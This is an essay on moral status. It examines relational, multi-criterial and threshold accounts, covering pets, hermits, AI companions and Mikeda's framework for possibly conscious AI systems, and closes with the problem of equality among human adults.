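If a child's moral status came from her ties to other people, an intelligent Martian would have only an indirect reason not to harm her, which is that it should respect the people who love her. McMahan compares this to the Martian's reason for being careful with people's pets.

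That indirect reason is a poor substitute for moral status. A second Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, on cognitive disability, describes two objections to it. Only the child's close relatives would have to treat her as an equal, while everyone else would only have to respect their attachment to her. She would also lose even this protection if her relatives died or abandoned her.

Some philosophers avoid the objection by giving up the first premise. They can say that humans have strong rights against one another, such as a right not to be killed, and accept that these rights do not bind Martians. This position is consistent, but it no longer explains moral status as most people understand it.

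The more common reply is that moral status depends on the capacity to form relationships. A squash player needs an opponent to play, but she keeps her ability to play when no opponent is available. A Martian can recognise the capacity for relationships in a child it has never met. Metz can therefore say that status gives reasons to everyone, and so can Jaworska and Tannenbaum.

This reply succeeds, but it means that actual relationships have no effect on status. A capacity for friendship is an ability like foresight or language, and it raises the same question of whether it is relevant to status. If an outgoing child and a withdrawn child have equally painful toothaches, it is hard to see why the outgoing child's should matter more. McMahan also points out that people with the most severe forms of psychopathy cannot have as deep a relationship with us as some dogs can. If status rose steadily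 with this capacity, those dogs would have a higher status than those people.

### Delon on vulnerability and partiality

Delon argues that actual relationships can give reasons to everyone, not only to the people and animals in them. He starts with the example of a Vermeer painting, which is valuable partly because of its history. A perfect copy would lack that history, and everyone has a reason not to destroy the original. So a fact about how something is related to the world can give everyone reasons. The painting has no moral status, since nothing can be good or bad for it, but Delon argues that relational facts can also give everyone reasons to protect beings that do have moral status, and that these reasons are part of those beings' status.

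One such fact is vulnerability. A vase is fragile wherever it stands, but an animal's vulnerability depends on its surroundings. Most domesticated animals are vulnerable because people have made them dependent. Delon thinks that everyone has a reason to protect such animals, and that people owe this protection to the animals themselves. (One of his examples, a laboratory mouse that scientists designed to develop cancer, fits less well, because an exact duplicate would have the same genes and so the same susceptibility.)

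The other fact is reasonable partiality. Delon allows that his cat has a stronger claim on him than on other people. But if he neglected her, he would wrong her, and anyone would have a reason to prevent this or at least to blame him. Parents depend on schools, health care and other people's support to look after their children, so other people have reasons to support them. Delon thinks that people owe this support to the children as well as to the parents. He adds that the partiality must be reasonable, so people may not discount a mouse's interests merely because they find mice disgusting.

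Delon is right that relationships can affect what everyone ought to do, but it does not follow that they change how much anyone counts. Suppose that one swimmer is caught in a current while her equally able twin sits on the beach. Everyone nearby has a reason to throw a rope to the swimmer but not to her twin, because the swimmer needs more help. Nobody would say that she also has a higher moral status than her twin while she is in the water.

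Partiality can also give outsiders reasons to act. If Ann promises to drive her uncle to hospital, everyone has a reason, partly for his sake, not to let down her tyres. The promise gives him a claim to the lift, but it doesn't make his pain matter more than another patient's.

Delon could reply that a being's moral status is simply the set of obligations that others have towards it. He gives this answer to the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, who distinguishes obligations based on moral status from those based on promises or personal relationships. On his definition, the swimmer's status changes when the current catches her. But this only shows that people have different obligations to beings in different situations, which a unitarian can accept.

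### An orphan and a hermit

An eight-year-old orphan might live in a children's home where the staff feed and wash the children on a rota but are fond of none of them, and he might be unknown to anyone outside. If moral consideration is based on the relationships a being has now, it is hard to explain why he should count as much as other children.

Kittay would point out that he could not have survived without care. But she defines a mothering person as someone who sees the child's wellbeing as central to her own. The staff do not see it that way, yet a child can survive if they feed him adequately.

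Kittay also considers an infant whose mother abandons it and leaves it to die. In our society, she says, other people would have been willing to care for the infant, and this is enough to give it equal dignity. But if nobody in the community would have taken it in, she says, it did not yet have equal dignity, although it might share in the dignity of humanity as a group. This is very hard to accept. Suppose a society despises an ethnic minority so much that no one would take in its orphans. On this view, the orphans would lack equal dignity because of other people's prejudice, even though they are the children who most need others to recognise their dignity.

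Accounts based on capacities do better, because the boy could form close relationships if anyone gave him the chance. They also explain part of what is wrong with his life, since he lacks something he could enjoy. If his isolation affects strangers' reasons to help him at all, it strengthens them, because nobody else will help. We would expect the opposite if moral consideration increased with the closeness of someone's ties to others.

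A hermit is an easier case for Kittay. Suppose a man has lived alone in the mountains for 30 years, and everyone who once knew him is dead. A hiker finds him with a broken leg. The hiker obviously can't leave him there just because nobody will miss him. On Kittay's account, he still has the worth his mother's care gave him, because nothing can change the fact that she raised him. On an account based on capacities, he has full status because he could still befriend the hiker.

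But suppose that decades of solitude have destroyed the hermit's ability to care about other people or do things with them. Metz would then seem committed to saying that the hermit has only partial status, because people can help him but he can no longer relate to them. Yet the hiker's duty to him seems the same. Metz could reply that the capacity is still there but blocked, as it is in someone who is unconscious. This would give a better answer about the hermit but make it harder to say when someone really lacks the capacity.

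### A pet and a stray with the same mind

Two dogs have the same temperament and mental abilities, but one lives with a family and the other on the street. A van injures both, and a vet who knows neither has one dose of painkiller. If each dog would suffer 10 units of pain without it, and the family would suffer 6 units of distress if their dog went untreated, then treating the pet prevents 16 units of suffering and treating the stray prevents 10. The vet should treat the pet unless the stray's pain is more than 6 units worse than the pet's.

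A unitarian can accept this, because the additional 6 units are the family's suffering. To test whether the pet herself counts for more, we can suppose that her family abandoned her yesterday and will never think of her again. The vet then has no reason to prefer her. If a present relationship with people raises a dog's status, she counted for more than her sister before her family abandoned her and counts the same as her sister now, even though her pain hasn't changed.

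Of Delon's two relational facts, partiality favours the pet, while vulnerability may favour the stray, who has nobody to feed her or take her to a vet. Delon says we have to weigh all the relevant factors in hard cases, which is reasonable advice about what to do, but it does not settle which dog has the higher status.

Unlike the vet, the pet's owners should treat her first, because they took her in and she depends on them. McMahan quotes the philosopher George Pitcher, who in effect adopted two dogs with his partner and believed that he cared about their welfare as much as a devoted father cares about his child's. Pitcher plausibly came to owe those dogs far more than he owed other dogs, but this gave a stranger no reason to think that their pain had become worse.

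People treat mice even less consistently, as Delon observes. They name pet mice, handle laboratory mice in batches and poison the mice in their kitchens. These relationships explain the difference and may justify giving a pet more care, but they cannot justify ignoring the pain of the mouse in the kitchen.

### Relationships with machines

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel apply relational ideas to robots and other machines. According to Pasandi and Pasandi's *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), Gunkel would replace the question of what a machine is with the question of how it relates to us. Coeckelbergh holds that moral status grows out of social practices and relationships. Part of the appeal is practical. If a machine's moral status depends on whether it has feelings, we may never be able to settle it, but we can observe how people live with machines.

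The difficulty of detecting feelings is a weak reason to base moral standing on something else. A doctor who cannot tell whether an unresponsive patient is in pain may give him a painkiller just in case. She does not conclude that whether he is in pain depends on how attached the nurses are to him. A relational philosopher can reply that moral standing exists only within our practices, so there is no further fact about it to discover. McMahan's objection to a similar view about people applies here. In the fairly recent past, many people with severe cognitive disabilities lived neglected in dismal institutions. If social practice determined moral status, theirs would have been lower then than it is now, and nobody could have said that the neglect failed to respect it.

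Pasandi and Pasandi turn relational ideas into a framework for regulating AI systems, which they call RELATE. They hold that moral consideration arises from relationships, that it comes in degrees, and that it should be proportional to a system's ability to connect, respond and sustain engagement over time. They also want it to take into account the environmental costs of running the system. They sort interactions into four tiers:

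| Tier | Example | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0: tool use | A search engine | Designers have ordinary duties to users |
| 1: instrumental relation | A system that learns which films someone likes | Users should know that it adapts to them, and how |
| 2: affective relation | A chatbot that remembers its users and mirrors their emotions | Designers are accountable for the effects of these features |
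| 3: deep relational bond | An app designed to be a companion | "Graduated moral consideration" |

Pasandi and Pasandi justify the highest tier by the imbalance of power between a system designed to produce attachment and a user who experiences the attachment as genuine. They do not claim that current systems are conscious. The imbalance is a good reason to protect the user, but it does not show that anyone could wrong the system.

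There is some evidence that users need protection, whatever the chatbot's own moral status. Pasandi and Pasandi cite a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. The students were lonelier than typical populations but felt that the chatbot gave them a lot of social support, and 3% said it had stopped them from having suicidal thoughts. A later study found that users' mental health measurably worsened when the company changed its chatbot's personality.

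Attachment can also be mistaken. McMahan imagines loving a garden snail called Cecil and considering it his best friend. He accepts that it can be rational to make great sacrifices for someone who does not love you back, but thinks it would be irrational to make them for Cecil, because a snail is not a suitable object of such feelings. So even a one-sided relationship depends partly on what the other party is like. In 2022, after months of long daily conversations with LaMDA, a conversational AI system, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that it was sentient. Pasandi and Pasandi stress that he was a trained engineer and that the system's design encouraged such beliefs. If a system's skill at conversation can convince an expert that it is sentient, strong conviction is poor evidence of what the system feels.

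Companies can also manufacture attachment. Pasandi and Pasandi say that designers deliberately add features such as persistent memory and emotional mirroring to keep people using their products. They cite an experiment with 1,163 participants, in which people gave an AI system more moral consideration if it had a body, expressed emotions, behaved helpfully or made its own decisions. They take this as support for their approach, but the experiment only shows what influences people's judgements, and a company could use the results to make its product seem to deserve more moral consideration.

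Suppose a company runs the same model in a companion app and in a program that checks tax forms. Thousands of people love the companion, and nobody cares about the tax program. The users' love does not give the model feelings. If the model does have feelings, the copy that checks tax forms has them too, and it is in the same position as the stray dog.

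## Combining the three factors into one judgement

A stray dog would get little moral consideration if we judged beings only by their present relationships, as would a newborn baby if we judged only by complexity or autonomy. An obvious response is to use all three factors, so that a being that scores low on one can still count because of the others.

### Warren's seven principles

Mary Anne Warren (1997) developed an account of this kind in *Moral Status: Obligations to Persons and Other Living Things*. She argues that no single property can be the only criterion of moral status, because each one gives unacceptable answers about some cases. Albert Schweitzer, for example, held that people owe reverence to everything alive. *Uni-criterial vs. Multi-criterial Theories of Moral Status* explains Warren's reply that this would make killing bacteria as wrong as killing people. A society that equated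 washing a wound with homicide would suffer terribly from disease if it condemned both, or from violence if it accepted both.

Warren proposes seven principles. The first three in the table concern what a being is like in itself, and the other four concern its relations to others.

| Principle | What it says | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for life | Do not harm living things without a good reason | Being alive |
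| Anti-cruelty | Do not kill sentient beings or make them suffer unless an important and permissible goal requires it | Sentience |
| Agent's rights | Moral agents have full and equal basic rights | Moral agency |
| Human rights | Sentient humans who are not moral agents have the same rights, as far as their capacities allow | Belonging to the human community |
| Ecological | Living things that matter to their ecosystems have a higher status than they would have on their own | A role in an ecosystem |
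| Interspecific | Animals that live in communities with people have a higher status than they would have on their own | Membership of a mixed community |
| Transitivity of respect | Moral agents should respect one another's judgements about what has status, where they can | Other people's attitudes |

Warren's account includes autonomy through moral agency, and relationships mainly through the interspecific principle. It has no separate principle for complexity. But according to *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status* (Lovering, 2004), Warren holds that a being's status rises with the number of relevant properties it has and with how much it has of each, until it reaches full moral status. On this view, a normal adult human has a higher status than a mouse.

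Warren applies the human rights principle and those below it only within limits set by other principles, rather than adding these properties up. None of these principles can override the rights of moral agents. A pet parrot has a higher status than the wild birds in the garden, but its owner may not steal a stranger's medicine for it. If a pet cat hunts birds that the local ecosystem needs, the cat's extra status counts only as far as the ecological principle allows.

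This ordering also helps answer an objection. Warren defends full moral status partly on practical grounds, since few people could hope to live well without the rights that come with it. Lovering points out that a racist who wanted white people to flourish could make the same kind of argument for giving full status only to them. He suggests that Warren could reply by putting what a being is like in itself before practical purposes. Adults of every race are moral agents, so no such purpose could cancel their rights. The reply would fail if purposes and relationships simply added points to a score, because enough points could outweigh anyone's agency.

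Reviewing Warren's book for Times Higher Education, Baroness Warnock agreed that moral status depends on several factors but complained that Warren never makes clear how far she feels bound by what people already believe. The same complaint applies to anyone who wants to give the factors numerical weights. If the weights are chosen to match common opinion, the result cannot be used to support that opinion. Choosing a way of counting neurons because it ranks people above elephants has the same problem.

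### Four beings and three ways to combine scores

Suppose we want a single total, and we give four beings invented scores from 0 to 1 on each factor. The beings are an infant whose family loves her, an octopus that lives alone, a hermit, and an AI agent that carries out tasks for many users, some of whom have grown fond of it.

| | Complexity | Autonomy | Relationships | Average | Product | Highest score |
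|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loved infant | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Solitary octopus | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Hermit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| AI agent | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.8 |

If we average the scores, the hermit comes first, followed by the AI agent, the infant and the octopus. If we multiply them, the AI agent comes first with nearly three times the hermit's product, and the infant falls below the octopus into last place. If we take each being's highest score, the infant ties with the hermit for first place and overtakes the AI agent. The octopus always ranks below the hermit and the AI agent, because both score at least as high as it does on every factor.

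A serious drawback of multiplying is that the hermit's total falls to 0 if the last person who remembers him dies and his relationship score falls to 0. Taking the highest score avoids this but ignores the other two scores, so the octopus could lose all its complexity without changing its total. *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status* (Timmer, 2023) describes two similar ways of defining a status-giving property: requiring one feature *and* another, or accepting one feature *or* another. In one of Timmer's examples, a being has moral status if it has sophisticated mental abilities, or if it is natural and part of an indigenous tradition, so some rivers would have moral status and others would not.

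Averaging the three scores requires a common unit. Anyone who does it assumes that a step of 0.1 in autonomy matters as much as a step of 0.1 in relationships, but the size of a step depends on where we put the top of each scale. The hermit scores 1.0 for complexity only because we made an ordinary adult the maximum. If we allow for minds twice as complex, every complexity score in the table halves, and the hermit and the AI agent tie with an average of 0.53, though neither of them has changed. But the order of the products stays the same, since all four halve.

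The averages also depend on the weights, which the table sets at a third for each factor. If we reduce the weight of relationships to 30% and divide the rest equally between complexity and autonomy, the octopus overtakes the infant. It is hard to imagine an argument precise enough to justify either 30% or 33% over the other. If we increase the weight of relationships instead, the AI agent overtakes the hermit at about 38%, and the infant overtakes him at about 49%.

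### Sentience as a precondition

We also have to decide whether a being needs sentience before any of its scores count. If so, and the AI agent is not sentient, the agent's total is 0 whichever method we use. The hermit then always comes first or ties for first, and only the infant and the octopus still change order depending on the method.

Treating sentience as a fourth factor would have a different effect if we average the scores. If we give the AI agent 0 for sentience and the others 1, the agent's average falls only to 0.50, just below the octopus at 0.55, so it would still have half the maximum score without being able to feel anything. If we multiply the scores instead, a 0 for sentience makes the product 0, so the fourth factor works like a precondition.

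Philosophers disagree about the precondition. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) reports that moral status is generally thought to require consciousness, and holds that minimal agency does not necessarily confer moral status. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite several recent authors who disagree. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that leading theories of wellbeing and of mental states together imply that some AI systems may have wellbeing without consciousness. Anyone who builds a combined scale has to take a side, because the AI agent's average is 0 with the precondition and 0.67 without it.

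### Counting one ability twice

Complexity and autonomy overlap. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* lists features that might explain differences in moral status or capacity for welfare, including general intelligence, long-term planning, abstract thought, autonomy and self-governance. A being can set its own ends by reflection only if it has some ability to plan and think abstractly, so these abilities raise its scores for both complexity and autonomy.

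Suppose a stroke leaves a man unable to plan ahead. His complexity score falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and his autonomy score from 1.0 to 0.6, so the average of his three scores falls by 0.20. If we counted the loss only under autonomy, the average would fall by 0.13.

Two factors can be correlated without double counting. A school can give its maths and physics prizes to the same pupils without rewarding the same thing twice, but it counts algebra twice if both exams include the same algebra paper. Planning is like that paper, because we measure it as part of both cognitive complexity and autonomy.

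We could try to solve the problem by averaging complexity and autonomy into one mental score, and then averaging that with relationships. The AI agent would then come first with 0.63, followed by the infant with 0.58, the hermit with 0.55 and the octopus with 0.33. The hermit drops from first to third because his mental abilities now make up half of the total instead of two thirds. But merging complexity and autonomy hides real differences between them. For example, the weather-forecasting computer has plenty of processing power and no autonomy. A better approach would count only what autonomy adds to complexity, but nobody has a way to separate the two.

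### Dependence and autonomy pull apart

Measuring relationships by dependence causes a different problem. As a child grows up, she makes more of her own decisions and needs less help. Suppose she scores 0.1 for autonomy and 1.0 for dependence as an infant, 0.5 and 0.6 at ten, and 1.0 and 0.1 as an adult. The two scores add up to 1.1 every time, although what other people owe her has changed almost completely.

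Multiplying gives 0.10 for the infant, 0.30 for the ten-year-old and 0.10 for the adult. This result is stranger, because she would count three times as much at ten as at either of the other two ages.

This problem doesn't arise for every kind of relationship. If we measured the ability to be a good friend instead, the score would probably rise with autonomy. But friendship also depends on understanding other people and remembering what matters to them, so we would again be counting some mental abilities more than once.

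### Matching factors to kinds of claim

The trouble comes from forcing different kinds of reason into one number. We can instead ask what kind of claim each feature supports.

| Feature | Claim it supports | What makes the claim stronger |
|---|---|---|
| The capacity to suffer | Protection from suffering | Worse or longer suffering |
| Autonomy | Respect for its choices | A better understanding of what it is choosing |
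| Dependence on others | Continued care | Greater need, or fewer people who could help |

In this combined judgement, complexity matters mainly because it makes some kinds of suffering possible, such as dread. If Tooley or McMahan is right about self-awareness, complexity may also support a claim not to be killed.

This deals with the ten-year-old easily. She has a stronger claim to make her own decisions than she had as an infant and a weaker claim to constant care, and we need not ask whether the two changes cancel out. It also gives better answers about the four beings. The infant needs someone to look after her for years. Nobody has to keep the octopus company, but an aquarium that captures it has to feed it and should not make it suffer. Believing that the hermit would be happier in town does not entitle social workers to move him to a flat there. If the AI agent feels nothing, it needs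 no protection from suffering, and whether anyone should respect its choices depends on whether agency matters without sentience.

Some philosophers would drop the idea of moral status. *Moral Recognition and the Limits of Impartialist Ethics* describes "moral status" as a convenient label for being owed some kind of moral consideration, and proposes asking which capabilities, memberships and relationships create which obligations. Oscar Horta, in *Why the Concept of Moral Status Should be Abandoned*, argues that the concept distorts our understanding of how to treat different individuals. Shepherd, in *Preliminaries*, keeps the term but treats it as "a kind of placeholder" for reasons to treat a being in certain ways.

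We can match factors to claims without going that far. Timmer separates the content of a being's rights and interests from the weight of the reasons to protect them. Perhaps only children have a right to unstructured time for play, as the philosopher Anca Gheaus's work suggests, and only adults have a right to self-determination. A child and an adult could then have different rights with equal weight. A being with more rights need not have a higher status, since a being with fewer rights might have ones that deserve more protection.

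Timmer adds that it may be impossible to rank all beings in a single order. One being might have more rights than another, while the other's rights have greater weight. A combined scale would rank them anyway, and would hide that there is no obvious way to compare a difference in the number of rights with a difference in their weight.

### A framework for AI systems

Mikeda applies the same distinction, between what she calls weight-based and content-based gradation, to AI systems that might be conscious. Her framework has five dimensions for assessing the evidence about a system. Each has three thresholds, and stronger evidence brings further obligations. The table gives examples from the middle threshold.

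| Dimension | What it covers | Example of an obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal consciousness | Having any experiences | Carry out an ethical review |
| Affective valence | Feeling good or bad | Keep bad states to a minimum |
| Metacognitive awareness | Monitoring its own mental states | Tell the system about significant changes to it |
| Self-narrative | Having a continuing sense of its own life | Preserve its memory where feasible |
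| Agency | Pursuing goals | Respect its goals where this is safe |

None of the dimensions concerns relationships, although Mikeda does want companies to be open with users who form emotional bonds with a system.

Within each level, weight varies with the strength of the evidence. If there is a 30% chance that a system feels a pain of 10 units, the expected pain is 3 units. This is a judgement about probability, so a unitarian can accept it without thinking that the system's pain, if real, would matter less than a person's.

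Mikeda offers two methods for combining the dimensions to decide how much protection a system should get overall. Under the nested method, a system reaches a higher stage only if it already meets the conditions of the lower ones, starting with evidence of consciousness. Under the counting method, the stage depends on how many dimensions reach which thresholds. A system with the strongest evidence of agency but no evidence of consciousness would stay at the bottom under the nested method and reach the highest stage under the counting method, because one dimension at its top threshold is enough. The counting method also conflicts with Mikeda's own view that the other dimensions become morally relevant only when there is enough evidence of consciousness.

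Mikeda applies both methods to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that remembers earlier sessions and can write new skills for itself. She finds only weak evidence that it is conscious, but puts its self-monitoring and self-narrative at the lowest threshold and its agency close to the middle one. She places OpenClaw at stage 1 by both methods. But if its agency is close to the middle threshold, it has presumably passed the lowest, so three dimensions have reached that level, which is enough for stage 2 by her counting rule. She acknowledges that neither method is fully formalised and a proper formula would have to weigh the dimensions differently. Her lists of obligations are more useful than her stages, because a developer can consult them one dimension at a time.

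### When claims conflict

Different kinds of claim can conflict even within one being. Suppose a future AI system has a distressing memory. Deleting it would reduce the system's suffering, but Mikeda's obligations also favour preserving it. If the system understands the choice, its developers can ask it. Mikeda requires something like consent before developers alter the mind of a system at the highest threshold for metacognitive awareness. The hermit can likewise refuse to have his broken leg set and accept the pain. An infant cannot make such a choice, so her carer has to judge what would be best for her.

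Conflicts between beings are harder, because one being's consent cannot settle what another is owed. Timmer distinguishes three kinds of priority:

- Lexical priority: one claim always outweighs another, whatever the amounts.
- Weighted priority: one claim usually outweighs another, but a large enough claim on the other side can win.
- Exclusionary priority: one claim prevents another from counting at all. On this view, a surgeon does not weigh a visitor's right to life against five patients' need for his organs, because their need is no reason to kill him.

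Timmer points out that a philosopher can give different kinds of priority to different rights. A person's right not to be killed might always outweigh the interests of a river, but preventing major damage to the river could justify a minor harm to a person.

Lexical priority is hard to defend when two beings differ only slightly. Timmer suggests a theory could reserve it for beings that are far apart in status and use weights for those that are closer together. This avoids a sudden jump at any one threshold, but it can make the ranking of claims circular. Suppose a rescuer can help only one of three beings, which have statuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 and stand to lose 5, 30 and 100 units. Their weighted losses are 5, 15 and 20, so the lowest being has a stronger claim than the middle one, which has a stronger claim than the highest. But the highest has lexical priority over the lowest, so whoever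 the rescuer helps, someone else has a stronger claim. She can avoid this by using weights throughout, which means helping the being with the lowest status.

Another approach compares what each side stands to lose. Emmerman-Mazner's *Beyond the Basic/Nonbasic Interests Distinction* describes a common method that separates basic interests, such as food, shelter, medical care and avoiding unnecessary pain, from all others. Under this method, an octopus's interest in not being cut up alive outweighs a diner's interest in very fresh seafood. The method gives no answer when both interests are basic, as when a medical experiment would hurt an animal but help a sick child.

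A man whose mother has dementia and depends on him is offered a job abroad that he has wanted for years. If respect for choices always came first, he could leave even if nobody would feed her, and if continued care always came first, he could never leave. He may be able to meet both claims by finding someone else to look after her well. If he can't, he has to weigh what she would suffer against what he would give up, and there is no formula for how much suffering outweighs how much freedom. But he doesn't also have to work out whether her diminished autonomy reduces the moral consideration she is owed by more than her dependence increases it.

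## Degrees of status and the equality of human adults

If dementia lowered a woman's moral status by weakening her autonomy, it would be hard to explain why smaller differences between healthy adults had no effect. Some adults reason, plan and control themselves much better than others. Yet most people believe that all adults are moral equals. The conflict is between three claims:

1. A being's moral status rises with certain mental capacities.
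2. Ordinary adults have these capacities to different degrees.
3. All ordinary adults have the same moral status.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. Adults obviously differ in their capacities, so one of the other two claims must be false. Unitarians deny that status rises with capacity. A hierarchist can either accept that a brilliant logician has a slightly higher status than her neighbour, or say that status stops rising at some level of capacity below that of ordinary adults. Kagan calls this conflict the problem of normal variation, and in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* he treats it as the most worrying of three objections to his view.

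### Arneson's puzzle and the equal wrongness thesis

In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, Arneson (1999) calls a closely related puzzle the "Singer Problem", because Peter Singer raised it. The problem is to find a principle that puts people above other animals because they think better, but gives all human persons the same status however well they think.

Arneson says the usual answers resemble a view on which moral status depends on height and everyone over six feet tall is a first-class citizen. If height matters so much, we would want to know why someone seven feet tall does not outrank someone barely over six feet. A Kantian who bases status on rational agency has to answer the same question, since some people are more rational than others.

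The philosopher David Gauthier avoids the puzzle by giving up equality. He holds that moral rules are constraints that self-interested people would find it rational to accept, and such rules give little protection to someone who can offer little and threaten little. Singer avoids the puzzle by denying that people have a higher status than rats. But Arneson points out that equal consideration of interests can still favour some people over others. If great intellectual achievements make a life much better, a genius has more at stake than an average person, and her interests will often take priority.

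McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, sets out the limits of the equal wrongness thesis, the view that wrongfully killing any person is as wrong as wrongfully killing any other. A person here is anyone above a certain threshold of self-consciousness and minimal rationality. The thesis does not apply to victims who have made themselves liable to be killed, for instance by attacking someone. It also covers only the death itself, so an agonizing killing can be worse than a painless one because the agony is a further wrong. In his book *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan assumed the thesis for the sake of argument, without endorsing or challenging it.

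People disagree about how far this kind of equality extends. McMahan describes a runaway train that will kill hundreds of people unless someone diverts it onto one of two side tracks. A 20-year-old is stuck on one track and a 90-year-old on the other. Some liberals would divert the train towards the 90-year-old because she has less to lose, while others think equality requires tossing a coin. *Killing, wrongness, and equality* goes further and argues that whether it is permissible to kill an innocent person depends partly on that person's age.

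We can learn little about moral status from disagreements about age. Someone who thinks the two people on the tracks have equal status can still spare the 20-year-old because she would lose more years. To test whether status differs, we have to make the losses equal. Suppose both people are 40 and have equally good lives ahead of them, but one is a brilliant logician and the other has trouble following a simple argument. If status rose steadily with reasoning ability, we should send the train towards the poor reasoner. Hardly anyone would accept this, so the equal wrongness thesis is much harder to give up for intelligence than for age.

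### The range property

Rawls bases human equality on two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, which people clearly have to different degrees. He argues that status depends on having these powers within a certain range, so everyone within the range has equal status. He compares this to being inside a circle, which he calls a range property. A point near the edge is just as much inside the circle as the point at its centre.

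Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who defends this approach, uses the example of being in New Jersey. Hoboken is just across the river from New York and Princeton is well inside the state, but both towns are equally in New Jersey.

Suppose we score three beings, Ada, Bo and Cleo, for the capacities that Rawls has in mind. Ada scores 59, Bo 61 and Cleo 100. If full moral status requires a score of 60, then Bo has the same status as Cleo, and Ada has a lower one. A defender of the threshold has to explain why it is at 60 and not at 58 or 62, and why the 2 points between Ada and Bo affect their status so much when the 39 points between Bo and Cleo don't affect theirs at all.

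Arneson agrees with Rawls that the two powers are relevant to status, but objects that Rawls does not say where the threshold is, and that calling something a range property does not explain why differences within the range are unimportant. People vary in how firmly they are committed to fairness and in how well they can tell which rules are fair. If these abilities are important enough to place people above animals, it is unclear why having more of them would not give a person higher status.

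New Jersey's border matters because legislatures and courts have given it legal effects, so someone in Hoboken pays New Jersey taxes just as someone in Princeton does. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* makes a similar point about other thresholds. The structure of water explains why it freezes at a certain temperature, and a school's rules explain why a certain mark is a pass, but no law of nature makes 60 the score for full moral status. If people set the threshold by convention, they could set it to exclude whichever group they disliked.

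One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to base equality on something that does not come in degrees. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposes that persons differ from other beings because they have second-order volitions, which are desires about which of their desires should move them to act. A smoker has one if she wants to act on her wish to quit rather than her craving. Arneson imagines an otherwise ordinary deer that, in the mating season, briefly feels revulsion at its desire to graze and wants that desire to stop. The deer would have a second-order volition, but this would hardly make it a person.

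A Kantian might say that people are equally able to do what they believe is right, since this takes no great intelligence. But Arneson thinks this ability also varies, because genes and upbringing make it much easier for some people to act on their consciences than for others. Even the ability to try probably varies. His examples of the deer and of a being that sets only a few ends in its whole life suggest that a capacity simple enough for everyone to have equally is too slight to support full moral status.

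### Looking no further than the threshold

The political philosopher Ian Carter tries to explain why people should disregard differences above the threshold. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), he argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque", paying attention only to their outward features as agents. A polling clerk does something like this when she checks that a voter's name is on the register but doesn't ask how carefully he has thought about the candidates.

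In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), Carter says that having moral reasons to focus on the range property is compatible with recognising that people differ in their capacities. He also holds that society does, and should, construct a person's status on the basis of the range property rather than directly on the underlying capacities.

Opacity has limits, since an employer has to judge which applicant can do the job. *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019) distinguishes two versions of the view. In the first, only the state must treat citizens as opaque. In the second, individuals must also do so with regard to basic capacities for agency, and the state must do so for some further capacities as well.

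Carter's view is attractive because it is demeaning to have officials grade one's ability to reason. But someone has to look at Bo's capacities to find out that she is above the threshold, and Carter has to explain why they may look that far and no further. He could say that only a being with enough self-understanding can experience such an inspection as an insult. This would connect opacity to the capacities of the person who receives it, but it would not fully solve the problem, because the ability to feel insulted by an inspection also comes in degrees.

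Christiano (2014), who grounds equality in rationality, ends with two options. We could accept that better reasoners have a higher status in one respect while everyone has equal status in another. Or we could treat differences above the threshold like differences in natural talent, which call for some redistribution but do not affect status. He leans towards the second, though he finds neither entirely satisfactory.

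On the second option, a government might give Bo free legal advice because she finds contracts hard to understand. This is a humane response to the difference between Bo and Cleo, but it does not explain why the 39 points between them are a difference in talent while the 2 points between Ada and Bo are a difference in status.

### Equality or superiority

Many philosophers reply that the threshold is vague but that its vagueness is harmless. Nobody can say exactly when a man becomes bald, but some men definitely are bald and others definitely are not. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects this reply. First, a vague threshold still has edges. If it is unclear whether beings that score between 55 and 65 have full status, then a being with 54 definitely lacks it and a being with 55 might have it, although they differ by only one point. Second, vagueness is less acceptable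 when more is at stake. Parents can tell their children to come home when it gets dark, but a being's protection from experiments shouldn't depend on such a vague standard.

The paper also considers the view that any degree of autonomy is enough for status. This view still needs a threshold, because autonomy depends on other abilities, such as remembering and comparing options, and a being must have some amount of these before it has any autonomy at all. The paper finds no principled way to set that amount, because philosophers have no account of minimal autonomy that is as clear as the scientific account of freezing.

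It concludes that moral theories cannot do without thresholds, even though the thresholds are arbitrary, and should therefore attach less importance to them. Crossing a threshold may raise a being's status moderately, but a large difference in status needs a large difference in capacity. This has an unwelcome result for anyone who believes that all persons are equal and that they count for far more than any animal. Using the earlier scores, suppose that a dolphin has 59, a three-year-old child has 61 and an adult has 100. The argument is then:

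1. The child and the dolphin differ only slightly in capacity, so the child's status is at most moderately higher.
2. If all persons are equal, the adult has the same status as the child.
3. Therefore, if all persons are equal, the adult's status is at most moderately higher than the dolphin's.

Suppose that "moderately higher" means counting for no more than twice as much. If the child and the adult are equals, the adult counts for at most twice as much as the dolphin. For the adult to count for 10 times as much as the dolphin, the adult would have to count for at least five times as much as the child. The paper argues that we should keep equality and give up the idea that people are far superior to animals near the threshold. It concludes, for example, that people may not harm dolphins or apes for entertainment or for modest medical improvements. On this view, people can still count for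 much more than mice, because mice are far below the threshold.

The best reply is to replace the sudden jump at the threshold with a slope. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) reports that McMahan and DeGrazia have both described views on which status rises gradually and then levels off. Suppose status is at most 0.2 for scores up to 50, then rises by 0.04 per point until it reaches 1 at a score of 70, and stays there. Above 50, a one-point difference changes a being's status by at most 0.04. If every adult scores at least 70 and no animal scores above 50, all adults are equals and each counts for at least five times as much as any animal.

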